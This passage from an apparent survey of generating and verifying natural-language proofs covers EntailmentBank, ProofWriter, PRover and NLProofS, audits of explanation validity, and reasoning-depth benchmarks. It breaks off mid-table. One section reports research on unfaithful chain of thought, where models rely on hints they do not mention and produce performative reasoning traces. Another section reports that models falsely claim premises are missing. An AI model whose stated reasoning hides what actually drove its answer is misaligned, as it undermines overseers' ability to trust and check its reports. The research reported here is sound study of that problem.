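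- Fine grain: each step makes a single inference.
- Explicitness: the tree includes all the knowledge that a young child would need to answer the question.
- Compositionality: the writer builds complex conclusions from simpler facts.
- Relevance: the tree ends in a statement that combines the question with its answer.

A drag-and-drop tool showed the annotator a ranked list of facts that might help, taken from a science collection called WorldTree. The annotator chose some of them, added any that were missing and usually worked upwards from the leaves. A second author then reviewed each step separately. The process took about 20 minutes per question and about 600 paid hours overall. The resulting trees contain 5,881 steps and average 3.2 steps and 7.6 nodes each. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the longest has 17.

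Dalvi and colleagues estimate that about a third of the steps apply a rule specific to the subject. The table gives an example of each of their six kinds of inference, slightly shortened:

| Kind of inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Reflective objects reflect light; a mirror is a reflective object | A mirror reflects light |
| Applying a rule | Species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor; rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics | Rhinoceroses and horses might share an ancestor |
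| Specification or conjunction | Animals need warmth to survive as winter comes; thick fur can keep them warm | Thick fur can keep animals warm as winter comes |
| Class from properties | A compound consists of two or more chemically combined elements; so does sodium chloride | Sodium chloride is a compound |
| Property inheritance | An animal's shell is usually hard; hard things can be used for protection | An animal's shell is usually hard for protection |
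| Sequence | Translation follows transcription; transcription leads from DNA to RNA, translation from RNA to proteins | Genetic information flows from DNA to RNA to proteins |

A strict reviewer would question two of these steps. The step about sodium chloride is valid only if its first premise is a definition, so that anything with this make-up counts as a compound. The conclusion about shells adds a purpose that is in neither premise, since a shell can be hard and useful for protection without being hard for that reason. Both steps meet the everyday standard that the annotators were following, so a step's inclusion in EntailmentBank shows that trained people found it reasonable, which is a weaker standard than logical validity.

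The collection also has only good steps, but training a verifier requires bad ones too. For *Entailer* (2022), an earlier version of that system generated one-step proofs of the wrong answers to 1,313 of the questions. Crowdworkers judged 3,673 of these proofs, labelling each premise and the inference separately. In one proof, a rabbit has six legs because rabbits are animals and animals have six legs. The inference is valid but the second premise is false, so a single label of "bad" would have trained a verifier to reject a valid inference.

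### An audit of written explanations

Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, tested how often explanations written or assembled by people are strictly valid. They examined WorldTree, QASC and e-SNLI, but not EntailmentBank. WorldTree, the source of EntailmentBank's facts, explains each science question in about six sentences and was built without crowdworkers. Crowdworkers produced the other two. QASC explains science answers with two sentences from a fixed collection, while e-SNLI explains in about one sentence why an image caption supports a hypothesis.

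For each example, the auditors listed the premises, including the explanation, and combined the question with its correct answer to form the conclusion. They translated both into first-order logic and decided whether the conclusion followed. Each explanation went into one of five classes:

| Percentages | Valid, nothing redundant | Valid, with redundant premises | Missing a plausible premise | Logical error | No discernible argument | All invalid (previous three columns) |
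|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldTree | 12.24 | 26.53 | 38.78 | 6.12 | 16.33 | 61.23 |
| QASC | 17.65 | 7.84 | 21.57 | 17.65 | 35.29 | 74.51 |
| e-SNLI | 31.37 | 31.37 | 17.65 | 9.80 | 9.80 | 37.25 |
| Average | 20.42 | 21.91 | 26.00 | 11.19 | 20.47 | 57.66 |

More than half of the explanations were therefore invalid, and only a fifth were both valid and non-redundant. e-SNLI's explanations were the best, but half of the valid ones were redundant. To explain why "four people are bandaging a head wound" implies that people are bandaging an injured head, one worker wrote "People are bandaging an injured head wound".

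These figures are reported too precisely. Valentino and colleagues report drawing 100 examples from each collection, but that would make every percentage a whole number. The simplest totals that fit are 49, 51 and 51, since 12.24% is 6 out of 49 and 17.65% is 9 out of 51. If the audit covered only about 150 explanations, sampling error alone means the average share of invalid ones could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 65%.

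The two annotators, both researchers in the field, also chose the same class for only about 72% of the examples they both labeled. Some of those disagreements may be about why an explanation is invalid rather than whether it is.

An example from WorldTree shows why the classes are hard to tell apart. Students are studying bean plants, and the question is which trait is not affected by changes in the environment. The right answer is seed type, and the explanation, slightly shortened, is this:

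- i: A plant's seed type is an inherited characteristic.
- ii: Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones.
- iii: An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
- iv: A plant is an organism.
- v: A bean plant is a plant.
- vi: "Trait" means "characteristic".

Most readers would nod at this. Written out as a proof, it needs two things that are not there:

```
1. A bean plant's seed type is inherited.                from i, v
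2. It is not acquired.                                   from 1, ii
3. The environment affects only acquired                 iii, with "only" added
   characteristics.
4. The environment does not affect seed type.            from 2, 3, iv, v
5. If a change in the environment affects something,     missing
   then the environment affects it.
6. No change in the environment affects seed type.       from 4, 5, vi
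```

Premise iii translates to Acquired(w) → Affected(w), but the proof needs the converse, Affected(w) → Acquired(w). As written, iii would still be true if the environment also affected inherited characteristics. Valentino and colleagues read iii as if it included the word "only", since people are often vague about the direction of a general statement. The remaining gap is line 5, which they consider plausible but forgotten, so they classify the explanation under missing premises. A less charitable annotator could have classified it as a logical error, because that class includes reversed implications.

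### Whether explanations should leave things out

One could reply to the audit that people are right not to say things like line 5, because a teacher who did would confuse the class. Valentino and colleagues themselves attribute the missing premises to people's habit of taking shared knowledge for granted.

The reply is fair, but it applies only to the explanations that lack a plausible premise. If we count all of these as good, about 68% of the explanations pass on average: 78% for WorldTree, 80% for e-SNLI and 47% for QASC. The other 32% have a logical error or no argument that the annotators could find. One QASC explanation is meant to show that chordates are vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system. The inference is as bad as the one about popes and the Vatican, and the conclusion is also false, because vertebrates are a subgroup of chordates.

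A few more explanations might pass by the everyday standard. Another QASC explanation is that plants need animals for reproduction because they need seed dispersal and animals probably disperse the seeds. The annotators found no discernible argument in it, although many people would accept it in conversation. They were not asked to apply the everyday standard, so the share of explanations that would fail it is unknown.

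Leaving a premise out is also risky because the reader has to supply it and may choose the wrong one. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) covers enthymemes, which are arguments with unstated premises. One of its test collections offers two candidate premises for each argument, and only one of them supports the claim. Stating a premise lets readers challenge it. Adding "only" to line 3 exposes a problem that the original wording hides. A gardener may object that a bean plant's height depends on both its genes and its soil, so the environment can still affect an inherited trait.

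The reply is about what to tell a listener, which is not the purpose of a reference proof. Dalvi and colleagues separate the derivation, meaning the full line of reasoning, from the choice of which parts to show a user. It makes sense to store the full derivation, since a program can shorten it for display.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) presents a dataset that records both standards. Each of its 200 short inferences is labeled for whether it is acceptable in everyday contexts and whether it is formally valid. With labels like these, a step such as the one about sodium chloride could be marked acceptable but not formally valid.

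### Written proofs that a program can check

Some newer reference proofs combine human writing with logic. In *P-FOLIO*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 1,430 proofs of up to 20 steps for FOLIO, an existing set of problems whose premises and conclusions people had written in English, with a first-order formula for each. The six proof writers had all studied first-order logic. At every step they noted which one or two earlier lines they were using, wrote the conclusion in English and named the inference rule. At first they sometimes used complex rules that seemed right but weren't, so Han and colleagues had them test each complex rule with a logic solver. Proofs of up to five steps took about five minutes on average, and longer ones about an hour. The writers then checked each other's work in pairs.

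The numbered citations make mistakes easier to find, as the paper's own sample proof shows. It concerns a building called the LaLaurie House, and these are some of its lines, slightly shortened:

```
5    The house is a creepy haunted house or a terrifying
     Halloween building.
D4   A creepy haunted house is not a skyscraper.
D5   A terrifying Halloween building is not a skyscraper.
D6   The house is not a skyscraper or is a terrifying
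     Halloween building.                                    from D5, 5
D7   The house is not a skyscraper or is not a skyscraper.  from D6, D4
```

D6 replaces "creepy haunted house" with "not a skyscraper", which requires D4, and D7 does the same for the Halloween building, which requires D5. The two citations are swapped. A few lines later, D11 cites D10, which does not exist. All the sentences still follow from the original premises, so a reader who skipped the citations would not notice the errors.

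Slips like these were the most common fault found when a solver checked the proof steps. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) had a language model translate the steps into logic and used a solver to test whether each conclusion followed from the lines it cited. Of 386 proofs, 202 passed every check. Of the 1,305 steps that reached the solver, 230 did not follow from their citations, but 191 of those did follow from the full set of premises. In one case, the writer concluded that some German politician had sat in two particular parliaments, but cited only the sentence about the parliaments and omitted the one identifying the man as a German politician.

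Ansari and Liza went through the remaining 39 steps by hand and attributed 11 to the model's translation, 7 to faulty formulas in the dataset and 21 to human reasoning. One writer started from the premise that a Harry Styles song was not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century, and concluded that it was neither. The premise only rules out both being true together, so one of them could still be true.

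On these numbers, people reasoned wrongly in 1.6% of the steps tested. This is probably an underestimate, because the premises of every problem in the sample entail the answer, so a step that jumped straight to the answer would have passed the second test, whatever it cited. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 57.66% in the earlier audit, which counted whole explanations, not steps. Still, people who know some logic, take small steps and have all the premises in front of them seem to make far more mistakes in their citations than in their reasoning.

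The formulas are a bigger weakness. Ansari and Liza dropped 354 problems because the formulas did not support the stated answer. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed FOLIO's validation set. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the entries, ambiguous sentences in 17.8% and wrong answers in 8.4%, and released a corrected version. In 9.1% of cases, the two reviewers initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct.

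They found almost the same share of wrong formulas, 42%, in 100 entries from MALLS, a collection that GPT-4 generated. In a third collection, they found no wrong formulas among 213 that students had written for textbook exercises and instructors had validated with an automatic tool. The exercises may have been easier, but the comparison suggests that checking matters more than whether a person or a machine writes the formula.

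In both ProverQA and FOLIO, then, a sentence may not match its formula. The mistake may be in the English in ProverQA, where the formula is written first, and in the formula in FOLIO, where the English is written first. For a new set of reference proofs, it seems best to have people write the steps with citations, let a solver flag those that don't follow, and have someone compare the flagged steps and a sample of the rest with their formulas. The sample matters because a wrong formula can also make a bad step pass. When Ansari and Liza inspected 50 steps that had passed, 4 had inaccurate translations. Some faults can be found without a solver. In P-FOLIO, 48 of the translated steps cite a line that does not exist, which a few lines of code could have caught when the annotator saved the work.

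## Generating proofs from stated facts and rules

Writing a proof is easiest when the text supplies every fact and rule the proof needs. The generator, the model that writes the proof, then needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to add premises. It only has to select the right sentences and connect them correctly. The RuleTaker puzzles are of this kind, and researchers have used them to compare generating the whole proof at once with deriving one conclusion at a time and combining the steps into a proof.

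### Choosing sentences and connections

Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *PRover*, produced the whole proof at once. (Their system has nothing to do with the similarly named PROVER of Ghosal and colleagues.) PRover doesn't write any sentences. It uses RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, to make three kinds of yes-or-no decision:

- Answer: is the statement in the question true?
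- Nodes: does this fact or rule belong in the proof? An extra node stands for statements that count as false because nothing proves them.
- Edges: does this sentence feed into that one?

The edge decisions can conflict, so a separate program assembles the graph. Let φ(m,n) be the probability that the model assigns to an edge from m to n, and let e(m,n) be 1 if the program includes that edge and 0 if it doesn't. The program picks the values of e that maximize this sum over all pairs of sentences:

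```
Σ  φ(m,n) · e(m,n) + (1 − φ(m,n)) · (1 − e(m,n))
```

It must also respect some constraints on the graph's shape. No edge may link two facts or run from a rule to a fact, and the graph has to be connected. For the question of whether Charlie is quiet, the correct graph is:

```
F1 → R1 → R2 → R3
F2 → R3
```

The graph has no intermediate conclusions. A reviewer has to work out that R1 makes Charlie kind and that R2 then makes him young.

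PRover got 87% of its proofs exactly right. The depth of a proof is the number of steps on its longest branch, so Charlie's proof has depth 3. Accuracy fell from 98% at depth 0, where the answer is already among the facts, to 65% at depth 5. On average, PRover found six of the seven edges in a depth-5 proof. Since about two-thirds of these proofs were exactly right, the failed ones must have averaged about four of the seven.

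The shape constraints raised the share of correct proofs by about five percentage points, but they can't detect a missing premise, because a graph that lacks a necessary fact can still be connected and well formed. In 42% of the depth-5 cases where PRover selected the wrong set of sentences, it omitted at least one necessary sentence and included no unnecessary ones.

### Writing the proof as text

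Tafjord and colleagues replaced these decisions with ordinary text generation. They trained ProofWriter from T5, a model that turns one string into another, and had it write proofs as strings that begin with the last step. With the labels from Charlie's world, his proof looks like this:

```
# R3%c1 & F2 # R2%c2 # R1%c3 F1
with c1: Charlie is quiet. c2: Charlie is young. c3: Charlie is kind.
```

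The sign "#" marks the use of a rule, "%" attaches a conclusion to the rule, and "&" joins two inputs. Read from the left, R3 gives c1 from F2 and c2, R2 gives c2 from c3, and R1 gives c3 from F1. The string includes the intermediate conclusions that PRover's graphs lack, but their wording comes at the end, so the model fixes the structure of the proof before it writes "Charlie is kind".

One version of ProofWriter learns to produce the answer and the whole string at once. The iterative version learns only single steps. Suppose that a theory C, meaning the facts and rules of one puzzle, implies three further facts I1, I2 and I3. Tafjord and colleagues turn it into four training examples:

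```
C                   →  I1
C + I1              →  I2
C + I1 + I2         →  I3
C + I1 + I2 + I3    →  None
```

The conclusions come in random order, except that each must follow any others its proof uses. Each example therefore requires at most one application of a rule, and the model learns to write a one-step proof along with each conclusion. Its input never includes the hypothesis, because the input is always a request for any single inference. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) explains that a model given the hypothesis tends to generate invalid steps that lead to it.

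To answer a question, a program runs the model in a loop and adds each new conclusion to the theory. In Charlie's world, with the open-world assumption, a correct run looks like this:

| Pass | New conclusion | One-step proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charlie is kind | F1, R1 |
| 2 | Charlie is young | "Charlie is kind", R2 |
| 3 | Charlie is quiet | "Charlie is young", F2, R3 |
| 4 | None | – |

In pass 2, the model's input includes "Charlie is kind" as another fact. After the model outputs "None", the program searches the sentences it has collected for the hypothesis. It finds "Charlie is quiet", answers "true" and assembles the proof by following the citations back. For the hypothesis "Charlie is not quiet", the program would find the opposite statement and answer "false". For "Erin is quiet", it would answer "unknown" because it has collected neither that sentence nor its negation.

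### Proofs deeper than those in training

Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on puzzles with questions up to depth 3 and tested them up to depth 5. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs:

| Depth | At once, closed world | Iterative, closed world | At once, open world | Iterative, open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.4 | 90.4 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 88.9 | 71.4 | 96.5 |
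| 5 | 27.4 | 87.8 | 35.1 | 86.4 |

The at-once model did well on proofs up to the depth it had trained on, but its accuracy fell quickly on deeper ones. The iterative model handles a deeper proof by making more passes, each about as hard as the one before. It may also have had a small advantage in training, because its examples cover every conclusion of a theory, and some training theories have conclusions six or seven steps deep that the questions don't cover.

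Much of this failure did not show in the model's answer accuracy. In the open-world test, the at-once model answered 93.7% of the depth-5 questions correctly, but only about a third of its proofs were right. In the closed-world test, a smaller version with 770 million parameters answered more depth-5 questions correctly than the 11-billion-parameter version (92.3% against 72.9%), but fewer of its proofs were right (12.4% against 27.4%).

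When trained on all depths, the at-once model did slightly better overall than the iterative one, getting 97.2% of proofs right against 95.4% in the closed world and 98.0% against 97.6% in the open world, though the iterative model had still been trained only on the shallower depths. The iterative model did much better with unfamiliar wording. On small handwritten sets of rules about birds and electrical circuits, it got 97.0% of proofs right, against 84.5% for the at-once model.

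### Asking about each step separately

Since the at-once proofs contain intermediate conclusions, a tester can check them one step at a time. If a proof derives "Charlie is kind" from F1 and R1, the tester gives the model only those two sentences and asks whether Charlie is kind. ProofWriter answers such one-step questions almost perfectly when there are no distractors. A proof is verified if the model confirms all its steps.

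Within the depths seen in training, nearly all correct proofs passed verification. But when the model was trained only to depth 3, 13.8% of its depth-5 proofs in the closed world and 16.4% in the open world were both correct and verified. About half of the correct proofs at that depth failed verification. Tafjord and colleagues trace such failures to the intermediate conclusions. A proof can connect the right facts and rules but state a wrong intermediate conclusion, and a score based only on the connections doesn't detect the error.

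In the closed world, the test has to accept premises like "Erin is not kind" unchecked, because the model doesn't see the whole theory.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that newer models also often include invalid inferences in their proofs but reject the same inferences when asked about them in isolation. Even the strongest models were inconsistent in this way. So it can be worth asking a model about each step separately, even if it is the model that wrote the proof.

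### What "faithful by construction" covers

Tafjord and colleagues consider this test unnecessary for the iterative version, because its proofs consist of inferences the model actually made. The order of the steps is therefore faithful to the model's reasoning, but the proof doesn't show how the model made each inference.

In the published example of one pass, the model writes "The cow is rough" first, then the numbers of the supporting rule and fact. The cited sentences may have led to the conclusion, or they may be a plausible justification added afterwards, which the loop was meant to prevent. One could test this by removing the cited fact and running the pass again to see whether the conclusion still appears.

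An answer of "Unknown" comes with no proof to check. It only means that the model wrote "None" before deriving the statement or its negation, and the output doesn't show whether it stopped too early. A mistake can also affect later steps. If the model wrongly concludes that Dave is blue, the program adds this to the theory, and the model may then derive that Dave is kind and young.

### Whether reasoning models depend on the steps they write

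Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, usually without a program that feeds each conclusion back to them as a new premise. Nothing in this setup forces a later step to depend on an earlier one. Research since 2025 has tested whether later steps do depend on earlier ones, mostly with mathematics and exam questions.

Some experiments slip a hint into the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models acknowledge the influence of such hints more often than earlier models, but notes that this doesn't make them highly faithful in absolute terms. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. When a model relies on a helpful hint without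 mentioning it, its chain of thought can look like an independent proof.

Other experiments use a model's internal activity to estimate when it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could identify the model's answer to easy recall questions from this activity long before it could be told from the text. On hard questions that required several steps, they found signs of genuine reasoning.

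In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for nine open models, checking at every step whether the model appeared to have settled on the right answer and whether the text had stated it yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. On PrOntoQA, Saparov and He's rule puzzles, agreement ranged from about 50% to 91%, depending on the model. In most mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing while the text continued. Replacing the text of such steps hardly affected the accuracy of the final answers.

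This kind of mismatch is not necessarily a fault in a proof. A person who sees immediately that Charlie is quiet will still write the three steps in order, with the answer at the end.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps contribute by having Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems and then finish each solution 50 times from every step. A step counted as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the original final answer by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were fairly rare, and on easy problems the outcome was often settled before the first step. In one solution, two similar-looking steps both begin by raising a possible mistake, but one made no difference and the other identified a wrong sign in a coordinate, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models that read the text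 were better than a simple baseline at identifying the consequential steps, but still did far worse than the data allowed.

Measuring a model's accuracy is no substitute for testing its faithfulness. *RFEval* (2026) found no reliable relation between the two after controlling for differences between models and tasks.

### The cost of deriving everything

ProofWriter's loop derives everything it can, so a single question can take 22 passes in the depth-5 set, where some theories have 21 conclusions. The at-once model needs only one pass. The loop needs more passes as the theory grows, whatever the question. If Charlie's world contained a thousand people who were all blue and big, the loop would derive 3,000 conclusions before looking up whether Charlie is quiet.

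Each pass also adds one sentence to the theory. In a few cases, the input reached T5's default limit of 512 tokens (pieces of words). Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens but can become less accurate well before the limit.

Tafjord and colleagues suggest exploring the most promising conclusions first, working backwards from the hypothesis, or retrieving only the relevant facts and rules. The first option requires a model that can tell a useful step from a dead end. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can choose the next step without writing anything down first. They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to tell the right next step from the wrong ones. In Charlie's world, only R1 applies to the fact that he is blue, so the lookahead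 is 1 however many steps away the hypothesis is. If another rule for blue people led to a dead end only after several steps, the lookahead would be greater.

When trained on gradually harder problems, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookahead up to 256, compared with about 45% when training covered the full range of difficulty from the start. Progress slowed in a way that suggests each model has a ceiling. Some of the skill carried over to ProofWriter's open-world questions, where a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 14.3 points higher with gradual training than without it. But errors still add up over a long proof. If each choice is 98% accurate, the chance of getting 50 independent choices right is only 36%.

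### Whether depth still hurts

A puzzle labelled depth 5 may not require five steps, because its maker may have overlooked a shortcut. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) tests for this by counting mandatory steps, the steps that every proof must contain under a given set of inference rules. In FLD×2, a collection similar to ProofWriter, problems labelled depth 5 have only about two mandatory steps. ProofWriter's depth-5 puzzles have 4.74 on average, and their smallest proofs average 5.05 steps, so the 2020 test did measure depth. However, ProofWriter's puzzles are narrow in other ways, and 85–90% of their facts go unused.

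Juran and colleagues then built English problems with up to 20 steps, all mandatory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the premises proved or disproved the hypothesis:

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |
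| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 89 | 40 | 13 | 10 |

Some language models can now handle proofs of this length, but a model that does well on short proofs can still become far less accurate on deeper ones. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell with depth even among problems with similar numbers of premises, so long inputs alone do not explain its failures.

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between models. On puzzles much like ProofWriter's, with depths up to 11, GPT-5 answered every question correctly and Claude Opus 4.1 answered 93% correctly. When random characters replaced the ordinary adjectives, GPT-5 still got everything right, but Claude fell to about 65%. Small models trained on depths up to 7 averaged 90% on the shallowest puzzles and 50%, no better than guessing, on the deepest.

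These tests score only the answers. On one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tasks, which requires complete formal proofs, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. On MATH 500, which counts only final answers, the three models were within four points of one another. The two tests use different problems, so the proof requirement doesn't explain the whole difference, but similar answer scores don't imply similar skill at writing proofs.

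Strong models still did poorly on much bigger proofs in 2026. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, gave eight reasoning models facts and rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and asked whether a statement was provable. All the models did well on shallow problems, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. The best one, GPT-5.5, was right 67% of the time at depth 20. These proofs are much larger than their depth suggests, because rules often have several conditions, each of which may need a further rule. A proof uses all the rules in the program, and a typical program has 95 rules at depth 10 and 1,820 at depth 20, so a typical proof at depth 20 is a tree with well over a thousand steps.

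Longer proofs need longer programs, so to separate the effect of depth from that of length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues also asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs. Accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. Program length also affected accuracy. Depth-0 questions only require finding a fact, and the same models had answered 99.1% of them correctly when the programs were short.

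As problems got deeper, many models answered more often that the statement was unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of 100 provable statements on the grounds that support was missing, although the program contained it. On the English problems, gpt-oss-120b also reported premises as missing when they were in the text.

Even correct verdicts of "unprovable" often lacked the right reason. Al-Negheimish and colleagues created each unprovable statement by altering one fact needed for its proof. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of these statements at depth 22, but the summaries of its reasoning identified the altered fact in only 34 cases. Another 21 attributed the failure to something that was provable, and the rest gave a vague reason or none. A language model sorted the summaries into these categories. When a generator reports that a premise is missing, a reviewer should first search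 the text for it. If the premise is there, or follows from other sentences, the stated reason is wrong, but the hypothesis may still be unprovable for another reason.

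## Generating proofs in open language

The text of a rule puzzle contains everything a proof needs, but a question such as why astronauts carry oxygen in their backpacks may not. Its proof depends on facts like "a human is a kind of animal", which the generator has to find or make up if nobody has supplied them. Unrestricted wording also makes conclusions harder to list and check. A program can list the handful of conclusions that follow from the facts about Charlie, but two sentences about volcanoes may support dozens, phrased in any number of ways, and no program can reliably tell which conclusions are valid.

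Dalvi and colleagues built three tests from EntailmentBank, their collection of science explanations. In each test, the generator gets a true hypothesis and has to write a tree that proves it. The tests differ in what else it gets:

- only the facts that the reference proof uses
- those facts mixed with distractors, about 25 sentences in all
- a corpus of about 11,000 science sentences

A tree counts as exact only if it matches the reference proof, so a valid tree with a different shape scores zero. Most of the systems below date from 2021 to 2024 and use versions of T5 with at most 11 billion parameters. Their scores don't carry over to current models, but anyone who asks a current model for a proof still has to make the same choices as the builders of these systems.

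### Showing or hiding the hypothesis

A generator that sees the hypothesis can aim for it, but it can also write whatever the hypothesis requires. Yang and colleagues, who built a system called NLProofS, give an example from EntailmentWriter, the generator that Dalvi and colleagues trained on EntailmentBank:

```
Hypothesis   The next new moon will occur on June 30.
Premise 1    A new moon is a kind of phase of the moon.
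Premise 2    A moon phase occurs 28 days after the last time it occurs.
Conclusion   The next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2.
```

June 2 is 28 days before June 30, so this conclusion is what the proof needs, but neither premise contains a date. Yang and colleagues consider "June" a hallucination based on the hypothesis. The date may instead have come from the original question, which EntailmentWriter also receives, in which case it would be a real fact that the step failed to cite. Either way, the step is invalid as written. NLProofS used the same premises to conclude only that the next new moon will occur 28 days after the last one.

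EntailmentWriter sometimes wrote the hypothesis as an intermediate conclusion and then derived it again in the last step, as it did in a proof about compression waves.

The iterative version of ProofWriter avoids this by hiding the hypothesis, and some later systems also hide it while the model writes a conclusion. This works for puzzles with about ten possible conclusions, but less well for premises like these two from EntailmentBank, which state that planting trees increases the number of trees in an environment and that tree roots reduce soil erosion. They support many true statements about trees, roots and soil, but only a statement like "planting trees decreases soil erosion" helps to prove the hypothesis that planting trees stops soil from washing away. If that hypothesis is hidden, the generator's input doesn't indicate which statement is needed.

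Yang and colleagues therefore give the hypothesis to the generator but not to the verifier, which receives only the premises and conclusion of one step. The generator can work toward the hypothesis, while the verifier has to check the June 2 step against its two premises.

### Writing the whole tree at once

EntailmentWriter works like the at-once version of ProofWriter but starts from the leaves. For the volcano example, it has to produce this string:

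```
sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot
```

The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, got 35.3% of the trees exactly right when it received only the needed facts, 25.6% when distractors were added, and 2.9% when the facts had to come from the corpus.

To find out what went wrong, Dalvi and colleagues read 100 steps from imperfect trees. Thirty of the steps were correct and another 13 nearly so. They sorted the failures into three groups:

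| Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The conclusion does not follow from the cited sentences | 47% |
| The conclusion repeats one of the cited sentences | 41% |
| The conclusion is correct but differs from the reference or is irrelevant | 12% |

In the invalid steps, the model used information from its input that the step did not cite. Ansari and Liza found that this was also the most common fault in proofs written by people. Adding the missing citation may be enough to repair such a step. The repetitions probably come from the training data, where conclusions often share most of their words with a premise.

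Dalvi and colleagues also examined 50 imperfect trees as a whole. About half had wrong or missing facts at the leaves. For example, an explanation of why mosquitoes fly towards carbon dioxide left out that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so nothing connected animals with food. About a fifth of the trees had the right facts but combined them badly. In one, the facts were that one person is in a dark room and another is looking in. The model concluded that the person looking in can see the one inside, although it was supposed to prove the opposite. Roughly a quarter of the trees were valid but had been marked wrong.

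A generator that writes a proof one step at a time can use its earlier conclusions in later steps. But if it can't go back and replace a step, an early mistake stays in the proof. Search avoids this by keeping several possible steps and returning to them later.

### NLProofS: search with a separate verifier

NLProofS has a generator, a verifier and a search program. The generator is a T5 model with 737 million parameters that takes the hypothesis, the supplied sentences and an unfinished proof, and writes the next step. Yang and colleagues made its training examples from reference proof trees. In each example, the unfinished proof contains everything below the step to be learned and nothing above it. They also included steps from other branches at random, so the model learns to continue proofs whose steps come in different orders.

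The verifier is a RoBERTa model that gives each step a score between 0 and 1. It needs examples of bad steps, but EntailmentBank has only good ones, so a program makes bad ones in three ways:

- It removes one or more premises.
- It replaces a premise with a distractor that has similar words.
- It copies a premise and uses it as the conclusion.

For the RuleTaker puzzles, the program also negates the conclusions of good steps. This costs much less than paying people to label bad steps, but the labels are only approximate. If the program removes "a mirror is a reflective object" from the step about mirrors, many readers would still accept that mirrors reflect light. And a copied sentence does follow from its original, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The verifier's score therefore combines validity, explicitness and usefulness.

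The search runs like this:

1. The generator writes one complete proof without looking back. This becomes the start of a graph that stores each sentence once, together with the best step found for it so far.
2. The program picks an unfinished proof from the graph, and the generator suggests several next steps. The program throws out any that cite a sentence not yet available.
3. Each remaining step gets the average of the verifier's score and the probability that the generator assigned to it.
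4. A new conclusion joins the graph. If the conclusion is already there, the program replaces its old step when the new one gives it a higher score, and updates everything that depends on it.
5. When no suggestion changes the graph any more, the program returns the best proof of the hypothesis, counting each proof as only as good as its weakest step.

With distractors, NLProofS got 33.3% of the trees exactly right. EntailmentWriter got 20.9% with a model of the same size. MetGen, a system by Hong and others from the same year, got 27.7%. MetGen works both forwards and backwards and takes the type of inference as part of its input. This required more preparation. Its builders wrote templates to collect extra training data from Wikipedia and labelled 400 steps by hand.

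Yang and colleagues removed parts of their system to see what each contributed:

| Version | Exact trees with distractors |
|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter as published, same model size | 20.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' own at-once generator | 27.1% |
| One step at a time, no search | 31.8% |
| Full NLProofS | 33.3% |
| Search with only the generator's probabilities | 31.9% |
| Search with only the verifier's scores | 29.7% |

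Half of the 12.4-point lead over EntailmentWriter was there before the generator worked in steps, so it must come from implementation details. Writing one step at a time added 4.7 points. Search with the verifier added only 1.5 points and doubled the time per question from 2.2 to 4.4 seconds.

Exact-match scores understate how much the verifier improved validity. When Yang and colleagues labelled 100 steps from each system by hand, 43% of EntailmentWriter's steps were valid, compared with 65% for the stepwise generator and 77% for the full system. These figures come from small samples, but they matter more than exact matches to someone who wants a valid proof, whatever its structure.

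The verifier matters most when the hypothesis may be false, which never happens in EntailmentBank. On the RuleTaker puzzles, NLProofS tries to prove both the hypothesis and its negation, then compares the scores of the two proofs. It answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with the verifier's scores and 67.0% without them. A generator trained only on valid proofs has had no examples of invalid steps, so its probabilities are unreliable for judging whether a proof of a false statement is valid. A current model told to prove something may need an independent check for the same reason.

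Yang and colleagues also tested which part was holding the system back. They gave the generator an oracle, a helper that adds the reference steps to its suggestions whenever their premises are available. In a separate run, they gave the verifier an oracle that assigns the top score to every reference step. These are the results on the validation questions:

| | Ordinary verifier | Oracle verifier |
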